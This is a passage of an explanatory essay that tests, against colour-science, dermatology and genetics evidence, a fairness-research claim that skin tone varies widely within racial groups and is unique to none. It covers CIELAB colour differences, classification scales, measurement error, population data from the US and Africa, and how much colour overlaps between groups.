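# Skin-tone variation within racial groups as evidence in fairness research

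## The argument and how skin tone is measured

Skin tone is the colour of a person's skin, mainly how light or dark it is, but also how red or yellow. Researchers who study fairness in artificial intelligence are interested in it because many systems analyse or generate pictures of people, and may serve people better or worse depending on how light or dark they look. These researchers are interested in race for similar reasons. A racial group is a socially defined category, such as Black, White or Asian, that people claim for themselves or that others assign to them. Fairness papers often cover the relation between skin tone and race in only a sentence or so. The argument is that skin tones vary greatly within every racial group and no tone belongs to one group alone, so a system that presents one tone as typical of a race repeats a stereotype.

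A compact version of this argument comes from Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025), in *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*. They had asked three versions of Stable Diffusion, a program that turns written requests into images, for photographs of people with various stigmatised identities, some of them racial. Tones differ widely among members of the same racial group, they observe, and none of them is "uniquely attributable to a single racial group". They infer that showing certain tones too often in pictures of a group can reinforce harmful ideas of how its members ought to look. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

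1. Skin tones vary widely within racial groups.
2. No skin tone is unique to one racial group.
3. Some depictions of a racial group show a narrower range of tones than its members have, or a range that is too light or too dark.
4. Such depictions teach viewers how members of the group "should" look.

Conclusion: such depictions reinforce stereotypes.

The steps call for different kinds of evidence. Researchers can investigate whether tones vary within groups, and whether any tone occurs in only one group, by measuring enough volunteers' skin with a good instrument. Step 3 compares pictures with people, so it needs a record of the tones that members of the group have. Without that record, a narrow range of tones in the pictures might be accurate. The step also covers two separate faults. A generator could give fifty people the same realistic brown, or it could give them a wide range of browns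 that are nearly all too dark. Detecting the first fault requires a measure of spread, and detecting the second requires an average. Step 4 concerns what viewers learn, which no measurement of skin or pixels can establish. Wilson and colleagues tested no viewers, and they claim only that overrepresentation *can* reinforce stereotypes.

They cite a 2006 psychology paper by Levin and Banaji and *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru's audit of commercial face-analysis software, to support the claims that skin tone varies within racial groups and that no group has a unique tone. Neither pair of researchers measured anyone's skin with an instrument. The claims may well be right, but these citations support them only weakly, and the more direct evidence comes from colour science and dermatology.

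### Race as a social category, skin tone as a physical trait

Wilson and colleagues describe skin tone as biological and racial identity as a social construction, and they object to images that present the two as equivalent. Calling race social means that people and institutions draw the boundaries between groups, and that these boundaries vary by place and period. The 2000 United States census, for example, used colour words for two of its five racial categories. Yet it defined White people by their origins in Europe, the Middle East or North Africa, not by their appearance, so a brown-skinned Egyptian and a pale Finn both counted as White.

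People named races by colour long before anyone could measure skin colour, and the colours assigned to each race have changed. François Bernier, a French writer who proposed one of the first racial divisions of humanity in 1684, refused to sort people by skin colour. He attributed the dark skin of Indians to the sun, grouped them with Europeans, and called the people of China and Japan white. The Swedish naturalist Carl Linnaeus did sort by colour. His 1735 scheme, which *Human Skin Pigmentation* reproduces, lists Europeans as white, Americans as red, Africans as black and Asians as *fuscus*, Latin for dark or dusky. The 1758 edition, which *The social, economic, political, and genetic value of race and ethnicity* summarises, instead lists Asians as yellow, using the Latin word *luridus*, or sallow.

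In 1775, Immanuel Kant also described a yellowish race and a red one, but his olive-yellow people were Indians and his copper-red people were the Kalmyks, a Mongol people. Johann Blumenbach, a German anatomist, settled on five groups, which he described as white, yellow, black, red and brown. He popularised the name "Caucasian" for the white one. According to *Prioritizing precision*, a guide to population labels for microbiome researchers, he also replaced Linnaeus's geographical order with a ranking by how beautiful he found each group. These colour words were names for groups, with a rank or a temperament attached, and a person's skin could be a poor match for the name.

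The word "ethnicity" came into use in the twentieth century, partly to replace "race". It refers more to shared culture, language and religion, while "race" refers more to skin and facial features. Studies of skin tone use both words for much the same lists of groups. Wilson and colleagues classify "Black/African American" and "South Asian" as ethnicities but note that many such terms could equally be considered racial. The colour scientists Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) let participants name their own ethnic group in *Skin Colour Does Not Define Ethnicity*, and acknowledge that the resulting groups are social and may hide variation within each label.

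Skin tone is a physical trait, unlike these labels. *Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity* (Del Bino, Duval and Bernerd, 2018) reviews its biology. Most of the colour comes from melanin, a pigment that specialised cells make and pass to the surrounding skin in small packets. Blood and carotenoids from food contribute a little. People everywhere have roughly the same density of pigment-making cells, but differ in how much melanin the cells produce, in its type, and in the size and arrangement of the packets. About fifteen genes have known links to ordinary variation in skin colour, so no single gene determines it and it varies gradually.

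Skin also tends to be darker where ultraviolet radiation is strong, as in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia, Australia and Melanesia, and the racial schemes put the inhabitants of those regions in several different groups. Light skin evolved at least partly independently in Europe and East Asia, through different genes, so similar tones can have separate evolutionary histories. Race and skin tone are still statistically related. Racial categories can be entirely social and still correlate with tone because the old schemes grouped people by continent, continents lie at different latitudes, and average tone changes with latitude.

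"Biologically determined" is perhaps a little strong, because sun darkens skin and age changes its colour. *Beyond Skin Tone* (Thong, Joniak and Xiang, 2023) cites research in which Asian skin grew darker and yellower with age, while White skin grew darker and redder. But a given patch of skin still has a measurable colour at any given moment.

### Colour as three numbers

Most of the measurement work uses CIELAB, a colour space that the International Commission on Illumination introduced in 1976. It gives every colour three coordinates: lightness (L*), which runs from 0 for black to 100 for white; a*, which runs from green (negative) to red (positive); and b*, which runs from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). Skin occupies a small region where a* and b* are both positive. The designers of CIELAB wanted equal distances in the space to look like equal differences in colour, and they approximately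 do, unlike equal distances in the red, green and blue values of a digital image.

Suppose that an instrument returns two colours from two people's cheeks:

- Colour A: L* 60, a* 11, b* 15
- Colour B: L* 58, a* 12, b* 16

B is slightly darker, slightly redder and slightly yellower than A. To say which of the two is yellower *relative to* its redness, one needs the hue angle, the direction of the colour in the plane of a* and b*:

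h* = arctan(b* / a*)

For skin, the hue angle lies between 0° (pure red) and 90° (pure yellow). A's is 53.7° and B's is 53.1°, so B is very slightly redder in hue despite its higher b*. Thong and colleagues brought this measure into fairness research because the usual scales measure only lightness, and two people can match on lightness while differing visibly in hue. They call a colour yellowish above 55° and reddish below, and light when L* exceeds 60. Wilson and colleagues adopted both thresholds. By these rules A and B are both "dark" and "reddish", although A's L* is exactly 60, so any increase would make it "light".

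The distance between two colours is their colour difference, ΔE. In its original form it is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance:

ΔE = √[(L₁* − L₂*)² + (a₁* − a₂*)² + (b₁* − b₂*)²]

For A and B the three gaps are 2, 1 and 1, so ΔE is √6, or about 2.4.

Because CIELAB is only approximately uniform, colour scientists later corrected the formula. The version from 2000, CIEDE2000, splits the difference into lightness, chroma (how far the colour is from grey) and hue. It then divides each part by a weight that depends on where in the space the two colours lie:

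ΔE₀₀ = √[(ΔL′/S_L)² + (ΔC′/S_C)² + (ΔH′/S_H)² + R]

The final term, R, matters mainly for blues and is close to zero for skin. The weight on chroma grows as colours become more vivid, because the eye is less sensitive to chroma differences between vivid colours. For A and B, the lightness gap shrinks from 2 to about 1.8 and the chroma gap from 1.6 to about 0.8, and the total falls from 2.4 to 1.98. Lu and colleagues use the Euclidean formula and Wilson and colleagues use CIEDE2000, so "ΔE" is a slightly different quantity in each paper.

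### When two skins count as looking the same

A color distance (ΔE) is more useful alongside a threshold below which people don't notice the difference. *Customizable optical tissue phantom platform for characterization of fluorescence imaging device sensitivity*, an engineering paper on artificial tissue, puts the smallest visible difference at about 1. Lu and colleagues used research on facial prostheses in which observers compared replicas of skin. Half the observers could see a difference at a ΔE of about 1.1 for lighter skin and 1.6 for darker skin, and half still accepted the match at about 3.0 for lighter skin and 4.4 for darker skin. Lu and colleagues wanted a difference that most people would see on any skin, so they set their limit at 2, a little above the visibility figures.

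Wilson and colleagues use a CIEDE2000 difference of 5 as their threshold and say that viewers may not perceive smaller differences. The figure comes from *Validating a Novel Device to Improve Skin Color Matching for Face Transplants* (2022), by Gornitsky, Saleh and colleagues, who wanted to help surgeons choose donors whose skin color matches the recipient's. They scanned and photographed 100 people, drew 60 random pairs, and had evaluators rate how alike each pair looked. Ratings fell as the CIEDE2000 difference rose (the correlation was −0.85) and dropped markedly above 5, so the researchers recommended a difference of 5 or lower as a target for matching donors.

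A ΔE threshold of 5 is a standard for an acceptable match. It is close to 4.4, the ΔE at which half of observers still accepted the match for darker prostheses, and far above the point where people begin to see a difference. Two portraits with a ΔE of 4 would probably pass as a good match for surgery, but most viewers could still tell the tones apart side by side. When Wilson and colleagues count images below 5, they are counting tones that look similar but not necessarily identical.

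Whether A and B count as distinguishable depends on the formula and the limit. They do under the Euclidean formula with a limit of 2, but under CIEDE2000 with a limit of 5 their difference is well within the limit. The two papers also make different comparisons. Lu and colleagues compare each skin sample with its nearest match in another group, while Wilson and colleagues measure how far each generated image is from the average of its own set. Both report the percentage that falls under the limit, but the two percentages are not comparable.

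### Sorting skin into classes

Clinicians and dataset builders often want a handful of classes instead of coordinates. The individual typology angle, or ITA, supplies them from two of the three CIELAB values:

ITA = arctan[(L* − 50) / b*] × 180 / π

Higher angles mean lighter skin. The limits below come from *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, a British study of devices that estimate blood oxygen through the skin. The right-hand column gives the equivalent lightness for skin with a b* of 15.

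| Class | ITA | L* if b* is 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Very light | 55° and above | 71.4 and above |
| Light | 41° to 55° | 63.0 to 71.4 |
| Intermediate | 28° to 41° | 58.0 to 63.0 |
| Tan | 10° to 28° | 52.6 to 58.0 |
| Brown | −30° to 10° | 41.3 to 52.6 |
| Dark | below −30° | below 41.3 |

Colour A has an ITA of about 34°, which is classed as "intermediate", and colour B has an ITA of about 27°, which is classed as "tan". Many people would struggle to tell these two skins apart, but they fall into different classes, as will happen near any boundary. At this b*, "brown" covers more than eleven points of lightness and "intermediate" only five, so the scheme draws finer distinctions among lighter skins than among darker ones.

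Del Bino and colleagues recommend the ITA as objective and independent of ethnic origin, and it closely tracks melanin in skin samples. Thong and colleagues are less convinced. Chardon and colleagues, who proposed the angle in 1991, studied the tanning of White skin and acknowledged that leaving out a* would be a drawback for other populations. The formula also includes b*, so yellowness affects what looks like a lightness score. If colour A's b* rises from 15 to 19 while its lightness stays the same, its ITA falls to 27.8° and its class changes from "intermediate" to "tan". For this reason, Thong and colleagues use L* for light and dark and keep the hue angle separate.

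The Fitzpatrick scale dates from 1975, when dermatologists needed to choose a safe first dose of ultraviolet A for psoriasis patients who had taken a drug that sensitises skin to light. *Melanometry for objective evaluation of skin pigmentation in pulse oximetry studies* recounts that the original questionnaire was for people with white skin and covered their reaction to the sun, regardless of their exact colour. Type I skin always burns and never tans, while type IV burns little and tans easily. Types V and VI came later, for brown and black skin. Del Bino and colleagues point out that the scale therefore classifies types I to IV by their response to sunlight, but types V and VI by skin colour or ethnic origin.

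That history makes Fitzpatrick types awkward for studying how skin tone relates to race, because the darker types are already partly based on race. Asian skin is conventionally classed as type V, but the Japanese and Chinese skin that Del Bino and colleagues describe is light or intermediate by ITA. Thong and colleagues also cite a survey in which up to half of dermatologists used the types to describe a patient's race or ethnicity. When people report their own type, only about two in three give the same answer if a researcher repeats the questions a few months later.

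Papers disagree on how well the types track measured colour. *A survey of skin tone assessment in prospective research* calls the correlation poor. In *Seeing Skin Tone Differently*, Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues (2026) found a strong correlation of −0.88 between self-reported type and ITA, which is negative because high types are dark and high angles are light. However, they deliberately recruited people at both ends of the scale, which generally makes correlations stronger.

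The Monk scale was designed with fairness work in mind. Google Research released it in 2022. The sociologist Ellis Monk, who studies how lighter and darker people fare in American society, helped design it to represent a broader range of people, as *Skin Deep* (2023) describes. It has ten shades, shown as flat patches or shaded spheres, and an annotator picks the one closest to the skin of a person seen directly or in a photograph. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023), by Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, introduces training pictures for the scale, which show 19 people who span the ten shades, photographed in varying conditions. The team chose people of different ethnicities so that annotators would learn to judge tone without thinking of race. Monk picked the reference picture for each person.

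The Monk scale has already replaced Fitzpatrick in some image collections. For *FACET* (2023), a test set for computer vision, three annotators looked at each person and could each choose several neighbouring shades, which yields a spread of answers instead of a single label. The accompanying paper warns users against treating the labels as a stand-in for race or ethnicity. The Monk scale does not capture hue, and Lu and colleagues criticise both it and Fitzpatrick for measuring mostly lightness. Adding many more swatches would not necessarily help. Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues also tried a commercial guide with 138 swatches, and participants and observers found many of the shades impossible to tell apart.

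### Skin on the body and skin in a picture

An instrument that touches the skin supplies its own light, which removes much of the guesswork, but not all of it. Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues measured the foreheads of 52 people with two commercial devices, a Delfin colorimeter and a Nix spectrophotometer. Each device gave almost identical readings when measurements were repeated, and the two ranked people from light to dark in broadly the same order. But the average ITA was about 36° lower on the Nix, a difference greater than the width of the "intermediate" and "tan" classes combined. One participant who reported the fairest Fitzpatrick type was classified as "dark". Draft American guidance on testing oximeters uses an ITA cut-off of −50°, and two people fell below it on one device and nine on the other.

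The devices' readings of the same foreheads differed by about 15 in plain Euclidean distance, several times either threshold below which two colors look the same. Much of that offset should cancel within a study that uses one device throughout, because it affects everybody's reading, but it would not cancel in a comparison of averages from two studies with different equipment. Laboratory spectrophotometers are more trustworthy, and Lu and colleagues use an archive whose contributors followed a common protocol for measurement and calibration. Even so, the field has no agreed gold standard.

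The colour of skin in a photograph depends on the skin and also on the lighting, the camera, make-up, editing and whether the person was blushing. Thong and colleagues call this the apparent skin colour and distinguish it from the true colour of the skin. Their method finds the skin pixels in an image, converts them to CIELAB and sorts them into five clusters. It then discards the two darkest, which are likely to be shadow or beard, and averages the remaining three. To test the effect of lighting, they scored portraits that another team had artificially relit. Lightness differed from the original by up to 6 points, while the hue angle stayed stable.

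A six-point shift in L* is enough to change the skin-tone category. If colour A kept its b* of 15 and only the lighting changed, its L* could fall to 54 or rise to 66, and the same cheek would be "tan" in one picture and "light" in another. Thong and colleagues do not regard this as a defect for their purpose, which is to audit software whose only input is the picture. If a face-recognition program fails on dark images of people, the apparent tone is the relevant one. For claims about how skin varies within a racial group, apparent tone is the wrong quantity, or at best a noisy measure of the right one.

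Varied lighting also widens the range of apparent tones, so a collection of snapshots will tend to make a population look more diverse in colour than it is. Thong and colleagues found less variation in the Chicago Face Database, a set of portraits taken under controlled conditions, than in two large collections of faces from the web, and they attribute the difference to those conditions. Wilson and colleagues asked their generators for daylight and a neutral background. The resulting images should vary less than web photographs for reasons unrelated to skin, which complicates any comparison between the two. Generated faces also have only an apparent tone, since there is no real skin to measure.

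## How much skin tone varies within a racial group

A drug-delivery study, *Micropore closure time is longer following microneedle application to skin of color* (Ogunjimi, Carr and colleagues, 2020), provides some useful evidence on how widely skin tones vary within racial groups. The researchers studied how long the tiny holes that microneedles leave in skin stay open, since a drug can pass through them only until they close. Their 111 volunteers were healthy adults between 18 and 50 who attended a clinic at the University of Iowa and named their own racial or ethnic group. The researchers measured the colour of each person's upper arm with a colorimeter. The table leaves out the only Native American or Hawaiian volunteer.

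| Self-identified group | Volunteers | Average L* | Standard deviation | Typical gap between two members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 23 | 64.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Bi- or multiracial | 10 | 61.1 | 5.8 | 6.5 |
| Asian | 32 | 59.8 | 7.6 | 8.6 |
| Latino | 23 | 58.8 | 7.2 | 8.1 |
| Black | 22 | 40.6 | 6.7 | 7.6 |

The standard deviation measures spread. If lightness follows a bell curve, about two thirds of a group lie within one standard deviation of its average. The last column gives the average difference in lightness between two random members of a group, which is 1.13 standard deviations under the same assumption.

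All of these gaps exceed the colour difference of 2 that Lu and colleagues treat as visible to most people, even without counting differences in redness or yellowness. Two random White volunteers would usually have visibly different arms, and two random Black volunteers or two random Asian volunteers would tend to differ more. However, the groups were small, the volunteers were fairly young and came to a single clinic, and some may have had tanned arms. These limits affect the exact figures more than the general finding, since Ogunjimi and colleagues did not select volunteers by skin colour.

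A newer American dataset could eventually give a better estimate. Hao, Matos and colleagues (2026), in *Skin tone and clinical dataset from a prospective trial*, measured the skin tone of 128 patients at a hospital in North Carolina, 57 of them Black and 56 White, for research on oximeters. They took readings at sixteen places on the body with a colorimeter, two spectrophotometers, three visual scales and two phone cameras. They criticize earlier studies for using race in place of skin tone, which could not account for variation within each race, but they do not report that variation themselves. Other researchers can apply for the data and calculate it. Few of the patients had the darkest tones, so the result might understate the variation among Black people.

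### Why members of one group differ

Members of one racial group differ in skin tone partly because skin colour varies with the ultraviolet radiation where their ancestors lived. *The evolution of human skin coloration* (Jablonski and Chaplin, 2000) confirmed this link by comparing satellite measurements of ultraviolet radiation with the skin colour of indigenous peoples. Del Bino and colleagues describe the current explanation as a compromise between two needs. Ultraviolet radiation breaks down folate, a vitamin that matters for fertility and the development of an embryo's nervous system. Melanin protects against this, which favours dark skin near the equator. But skin also needs some ultraviolet light to make vitamin D, which favours lighter skin where the sun is weak. A racial group whose members have ancestors from different latitudes will therefore contain some of this gradient.

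Martin, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *An Unexpectedly Complex Architecture for Skin Pigmentation in Africans*, assembled readings for 4,712 people from 32 populations and found that latitude accounted for about half of the variation (R² = 0.53). Like most geneticists who study skin colour, they used the melanin index instead of L*. It depends on R, the fraction of red light that the skin reflects:

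M = 100 × log₁₀(1 / R)

Darker skin reflects less red light and has a higher index.

Martin and colleagues also found that populations near the equator have more varied skin tones as well as darker ones. The variance (the standard deviation squared) was more than ten times as large among Ghanaians as among the Irish. South Asians had about four times the variance of Europeans and more than three times that of East Asians. The index exaggerates these contrasts somewhat because it stretches differences between dark skins more than L* does. The spread still narrowed with distance from the equator when measured relative to the average, but this relationship was much weaker (R² = 0.14). The premise therefore holds less strongly for Europeans and East Asians than for many other groups, which is consistent with the small standard deviation among the White volunteers in Iowa.

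Skin colour also varies among people whose ancestors lived in the same region, largely for genetic reasons. Martin and colleagues studied the ‡Khomani San and the Nama, two of the KhoeSan peoples indigenous to southern Africa. They measured skin colour on the inner upper arm, which gets little sun. They used family trees to estimate a heritability of 0.96, so inherited differences accounted for nearly all the variation in untanned colour within the sample. Yet fourteen genes with known links to skin colour accounted for only about 8% of the variation, a share too small to distinguish from zero. They conclude that more than fifty locations in the genome, and probably far more, contribute to KhoeSan skin colour, mostly with small effects.

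Single genes can also affect skin tone. *Genomic Ancestry, Self-Reported "Color" and Quantitative Measures of Skin Pigmentation*, a study of Brazilian siblings of mixed ancestry, found that, after adjusting for overall ancestry, people with two copies of the darker version of the gene SLC24A5 had a melanin index about 5 points higher than people with two copies of the lighter version. Siblings can inherit different versions from the same parents, so they can differ in skin tone without differing in race.

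Mixed ancestry can widen the range much further. Most people in Cape Verde, a group of islands off West Africa, have both African and European ancestors. According to *The Admixture Structure and Genetic Variation of the Archipelago of Cape Verde*, the melanin index there ranges from 29.6 to 97.9, with an average of 53.4. The highest reading is slightly above the average for Ghana. Averages also differ between islands, from 50.2 on Fogo to 63.2 on Santiago, where people have more West African ancestry.

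Mixed ancestry can make skin tone vary more within a group without changing the average. Martin and colleagues compared KhoeSan people who had more than 90% KhoeSan ancestry with those who had less. Average skin colour was about the same in both groups, but it varied more among those with less KhoeSan ancestry. Their other ancestors included Europeans, who were lighter than the KhoeSan, and Bantu-speaking Africans, who were darker.

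Sun exposure adds differences that people do not inherit. Martin and colleagues measured tanning by subtracting the reading at the inner arm from the reading at the wrist. Men's tans were on average 6.2 points deeper than women's, and tans deepened by 0.18 points per year of age, or about 5 points over thirty years. Tanning had no detectable heritability. In the Cape Verde study, however, men and women had similar averages (53.8 and 53.2), and the index did not correlate with age. Faces get much more sun than inner arms, so the inner-arm readings in the genetic studies leave out variation that would appear in photographs of faces.

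### The range within Africa

Africa has a wider range of skin colour than any other continent, but until recently geneticists had studied pigmentation mainly in Europeans, Asians and people of mixed ancestry. Martin and colleagues' paper was one of two large African studies in 2017. Crawford, Tishkoff and colleagues published the other in *Science*, and Science in the Classroom's *Out of Africa* reprints it with notes for students. Crawford and colleagues measured melanin on the inner arms of 2,092 people in Ethiopia, Tanzania and Botswana, and the melanin index ranged from about 50 to more than 125. The darkest people were Nilo-Saharan-speaking herders in East Africa, and the lightest were San hunter-gatherers in the south. The paper describes the San as almost as light as Asians, presumably meaning East Asians.

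The researchers then looked for genetic variants that could explain the differences, using DNA from 1,570 of the participants. Four regions of the genome accounted for about 29% of the variation. The strongest association was with the gene SLC24A5. The version associated with lighter skin is common in Europe and probably reached East Africa within the past several thousand years, through migration from western Eurasia. In Ethiopian and Tanzanian populations with much Afroasiatic ancestry, it makes up 28% to 50% of the copies of the gene.

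Recent migration explains only part of the range. At the other three genomic regions, both lighter and darker variants have existed for hundreds of thousands of years, in most cases since before modern humans appeared. Africans therefore already varied in skin tone before they mixed with outsiders.

Martin and colleagues' averages give a sense of how much populations differ within the continent and its islands:

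| Population | Average melanin index | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ghanaians | 96.0 | 10.9 |
| Xhosa (South Africa) | 67.1 | 7.5 |
| ‡Khomani San (South Africa) | 57.6 | 10.1 |
| Cape Verdeans | 55.4 | 13.0 |
| Coloured South Africans | 53.1 | 8.5 |
| Nama (South Africa) | 52.1 | 8.9 |

"Coloured" is a South African category for people of mixed ancestry. The Ghanaian average is 44 points above the Nama average, a gap at least four times the standard deviation of either population. By the formula, typical Nama skin reflects nearly three times as much red light as typical Ghanaian skin. Skin tone in Africa thus differs greatly between populations and also varies within them. A researcher who measured only Ghanaians would find considerable variation but miss most of the lighter half of the African range.

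### An exception to a familiar rule about genes

People often support claims about variation within races with a famous result from genetics: there is more variation within human groups than between them. Richard Lewontin, an American geneticist, published it in 1972. *Diversity and its causes* describes his data, which covered 17 blood groups and enzymes in populations that he sorted into seven races. For each gene he calculated a measure of diversity:

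H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of version i of the gene. H is zero if everyone has the same version and rises as versions become more numerous and more evenly mixed.

Lewontin calculated genetic diversity (H) for local populations, for races and for the whole species. If local populations are almost as diverse as the species, little of the diversity lies between them. He found 85.4% of the diversity within populations, 8.3% between populations of the same race, and 6.3% between races (Novembre, 2022, *The background and legacy of Lewontin's apportionment of human genetic diversity*). Later studies with other kinds of genetic data have mostly put the share within populations between 80% and 95%. *Genes, culture, and scientific racism* gives a more recent estimate of 93% within populations and 4% among continents.

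Unlike most genetic variation, most variation in skin colour is between world regions. In 2002 the anthropologist John Relethford attributed about 88% of the variance to differences between regions, 3% to differences between populations in the same region, and 9% to differences within populations. Novembre combines the first two figures and reports 91% between populations. Parra, in *Human Pigmentation Variation*, calls pigmentation an "atypical trait" for this reason. Relethford's *Race and global patterns of phenotypic variation* (2009) describes regional differences in skull measurements as comparable to those in genetic markers, although *Multivariate apportionment of global human craniometric diversity* reports that some aspects of skull shape differ more than most genes do.

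Natural selection is the main reason skin tone differs so much between populations. At a typical gene, human populations differ little because they have had too little time apart and too much migration between them. But ultraviolet radiation has favored different variants of pigmentation genes at different latitudes. Crawford and colleagues report extreme examples using F_ST, which runs from 0, when two populations have the same mix of variants, to 1, when they share none. At one variant near the gene TMEM138, the F_ST between Nilo-Saharan East Africans and people of European descent was 0.98.

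People noticed that skin colour was an exception long before they knew about genes. Novembre quotes Robert FitzRoy, the captain of HMS *Beagle*, who wrote in 1839 that most nations differ less from each other than two individuals of the same nation do, "colour and hair alone excepted". Lewontin pointed out that measuring racial differences with the traits people used to define races overestimates how different the races are in general. Colour was one of those traits, which is partly why he turned to blood groups and enzymes. His 85% figure is not an estimate for skin tone, and a fairness paper that cited it as one would be mistaken.

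### Wide variation and large average differences

Relethford's result might seem to refute the claim that skin tone varies widely within racial groups, since only 9% of the variance lies within populations. But 9% of a very large total can still be a lot. Variance divides into two parts:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance of the group averages

With equal weight on each group, 81% of the variance in L* among the Black and White volunteers in Iowa is between the groups. The group averages are 24.1 apart, so each is about 12 points from the midpoint, which gives a between-group variance of about 145. The variances within the groups are 45 and 22, which average about 34, so the total variance is about 179.

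For these two groups, skin tone does not vary more within groups than between them. Yet two random Black volunteers still differ by about 7.6 points of lightness, which is easy to see. That figure does not depend on how far their average is from the White volunteers' average. Wilson and colleagues' premise requires only that differences within a group be large enough to see, not that they be larger than the differences between groups.

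The share of variance between groups also depends on which groups are compared. It is 65% when the Black, White, Asian and Latino volunteers are all included. Without the Black volunteers, it falls to 13%, with 87% of the variance within groups, which is close to Lewontin's split for genes. A statement about "variation within and between races" can therefore be right or wrong for the same clinic's volunteers, depending on which groups it covers.

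Relethford's 2009 paper argues that a large share of variance in skin colour between regions does not justify dividing humanity into races by colour. Skin colour changes gradually from place to place, so any boundary between a "dark" race and a "light" one is arbitrary, and so is the number of races. Populations at opposite ends of the gradient can differ greatly in colour without a sharp break anywhere between them.

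Colour is also a poor guide to how closely populations are related. The website Mixed Race Studies reproduces a passage comparing tropical Africans and Melanesians, who have similarly dark skin but live on opposite sides of the world and are genetically very different. Europeans are much lighter than both but genetically intermediate between them. Classifying the three populations by colour would therefore group the two that are genetically furthest apart.

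Crawford and colleagues found that many South Asians and Melanesians have the same variants for dark skin as Africans at several genes, and inherited them from common ancestors, so their dark skin is not simply a separate adaptation to similar sunlight. But populations that share some old pigmentation variants are not necessarily closely related in the rest of the genome. Sarah Tishkoff, who helped lead the study, told Gibbons (2017), in *There is so much diversity in Africans*, that skin colour cannot be used to classify humans and that there is "no such thing as an African race".

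### How the boundaries of a group affect its range

Variation within a racial group depends partly on how many populations the label covers. Suppose two populations each have a standard deviation of 5 points of skin lightness, and their averages are 12 points apart. If a researcher combines equal numbers from each into one category, the standard deviation rises to about 7.8.

Skin tone varies widely within the category "Asian." The Japanese and Chinese skin that Del Bino and colleagues sorted by ITA was all light or intermediate, but skin in India and Thailand ranged from light to dark, which covers five of the six classes. An American form can classify people from all four countries as "Asian." Ogunjimi and colleagues' Asian volunteers had the largest standard deviation in the study. Three fell into the darkest of its three bands of lightness, 21 into the middle and eight into the lightest.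 A sample of only Japanese volunteers would probably have varied much less.

The other broad categories also cover several classes. Del Bino and colleagues found that White people in France, Russia and the United States ranged from light to tan, Hispanic people in Brazil, Mexico and the United States from light to brown, and people of African descent in France and the United States from intermediate to dark. Class counts are a crude measure of spread, since the classes differ in width and one unusual person can add a class, but they still suggest that no broad racial category has a single tone.

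"Black" in the United States and "African" in a genetic study refer to different sets of people. Most African Americans descend largely from West and Central Africans and also have some European ancestry. In *Identification of a novel locus associated with skin colour in African-admixed populations*, Hernandez-Pacheco (2017) studied African Americans alongside Puerto Ricans, whom American forms usually count as Hispanic or Latino, and described both groups as African-admixed. The range of skin tones that Crawford and colleagues measured is good evidence about Africans but weak evidence about Black Americans, because few Black Americans have ancestors from the Nilo-Saharan and San groups at its two ends.

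To claim that a set of pictures shows too few skin tones, researchers therefore have to decide which population the pictures should represent. Images of Black people that vary in skin tone as much as the 22 volunteers in Iowa might be reasonably accurate for the United States, but they would vary too little to represent everyone from the Nama to the herders of East Africa.

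## Overlap between groups and what "no unique tone" means

Two groups can each contain a wide range of skin tones without sharing any of them, so the second premise, that no tone is unique to one racial group, needs its own evidence. The most direct evidence is the 2026 study by Lu and colleagues, which compared 14,532 readings from 2,106 people in eight ethnic groups. The readings came from the International Skin Spectra Archive, a public collection of skin measurements.

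Laboratories in eight countries gathered the data between 2012 and 2024 (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025, *The International Skin Spectra Archive (ISSA)*). Researchers held a spectrophotometer gently against clean, healthy skin, so make-up could not affect the result. Participants were adults who stated their own ethnicity or nationality. Each laboratory measured four to ten places on the body, always including the forehead, the cheek and the back of the hand. The 2026 study used ten body sites, including the neck, the inner arm and the palm.

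The table lists the results from the lightest group to the darkest, with standard deviations in brackets. The last column is the average colour difference between a reading and its group's average colour.

| Group | People | Readings | Lightness (L*) | Yellowness (b*) | ΔE from group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 118 | 944 | 63.5 (4.2) | 17.0 (2.6) | 5.1 |
| Caucasian | 352 | 2,376 | 61.2 (5.4) | 14.7 (2.7) | 6.3 |
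| Arabian | 107 | 963 | 60.2 (6.5) | 17.9 (2.5) | 6.5 |
| Chinese | 370 | 2,736 | 59.8 (4.3) | 16.7 (2.4) | 5.2 |
| Iraqi | 149 | 1,183 | 57.3 (5.5) | 15.8 (2.4) | 6.0 |
| Thai | 708 | 4,112 | 56.4 (5.6) | 19.0 (2.6) | 5.8 |
| Pakistani | 157 | 1,289 | 52.7 (6.4) | 17.9 (2.3) | 6.4 |
| African | 145 | 929 | 39.6 (6.7) | 14.4 (4.3) | 6.9 |

Average redness (a*) ranges only from 9.8 to 11.0 across the groups, so most of the separation is in lightness. Seven of the groups have average lightness values within 11 points of each other, and the African average is 13 points below the lowest of these.

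Lu and colleagues conclude that variation within groups often exceeds the differences between them. That is a fair description of the seven lighter groups, where 27% of the variance in L* is between groups. Adding the African group raises that share to about 61% if all eight groups count equally.

### Two ways to count shared colours

Lu and colleagues measured overlap in two ways. One looks for matches between individual readings. To compare Caucasian skin with Chinese skin, for example, they:

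1. took one Caucasian reading and calculated its colour difference from every Chinese reading;
2. kept the smallest of these differences;
3. counted the reading as matched if that difference was below 2, the limit they chose as visible to most people;
4. repeated this for every Caucasian reading and calculated the percentage with a match.

Of the Caucasian readings, 92.3% had a Chinese match, while 98.4% of Chinese readings had a Caucasian match. Across all 56 comparisons among the eight groups, counting each pair once in each direction, the median overlap was 89.4% (95% confidence interval 81.5% to 91.9%). The highest overlap, 99.0%, was between the Japanese and Caucasian groups. Overlap was lowest between the African group and the others, especially the lighter groups.

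The median barely reflects these low figures, because only 14 of the 56 comparisons involve the African group and any comparison below the median could fall to zero without changing it. Lu and colleagues say the low overlap highlights the broader diversity of darker skin, but a lack of matches shows only that a group's colours are far from those of other groups. A group whose members all had the same very dark skin would also have few matches.

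The other method compares the ranges of colour that the groups occupy. Lu and colleagues divided CIELAB space into cubes measuring 3 units on each side and, for each group, marked the cubes that contained at least one reading. They removed any marked cube whose six neighbours were all empty, as a likely outlier, and filled any empty cube whose six neighbours were all occupied. They then calculated what percentage of one group's cubes the other group also occupied.

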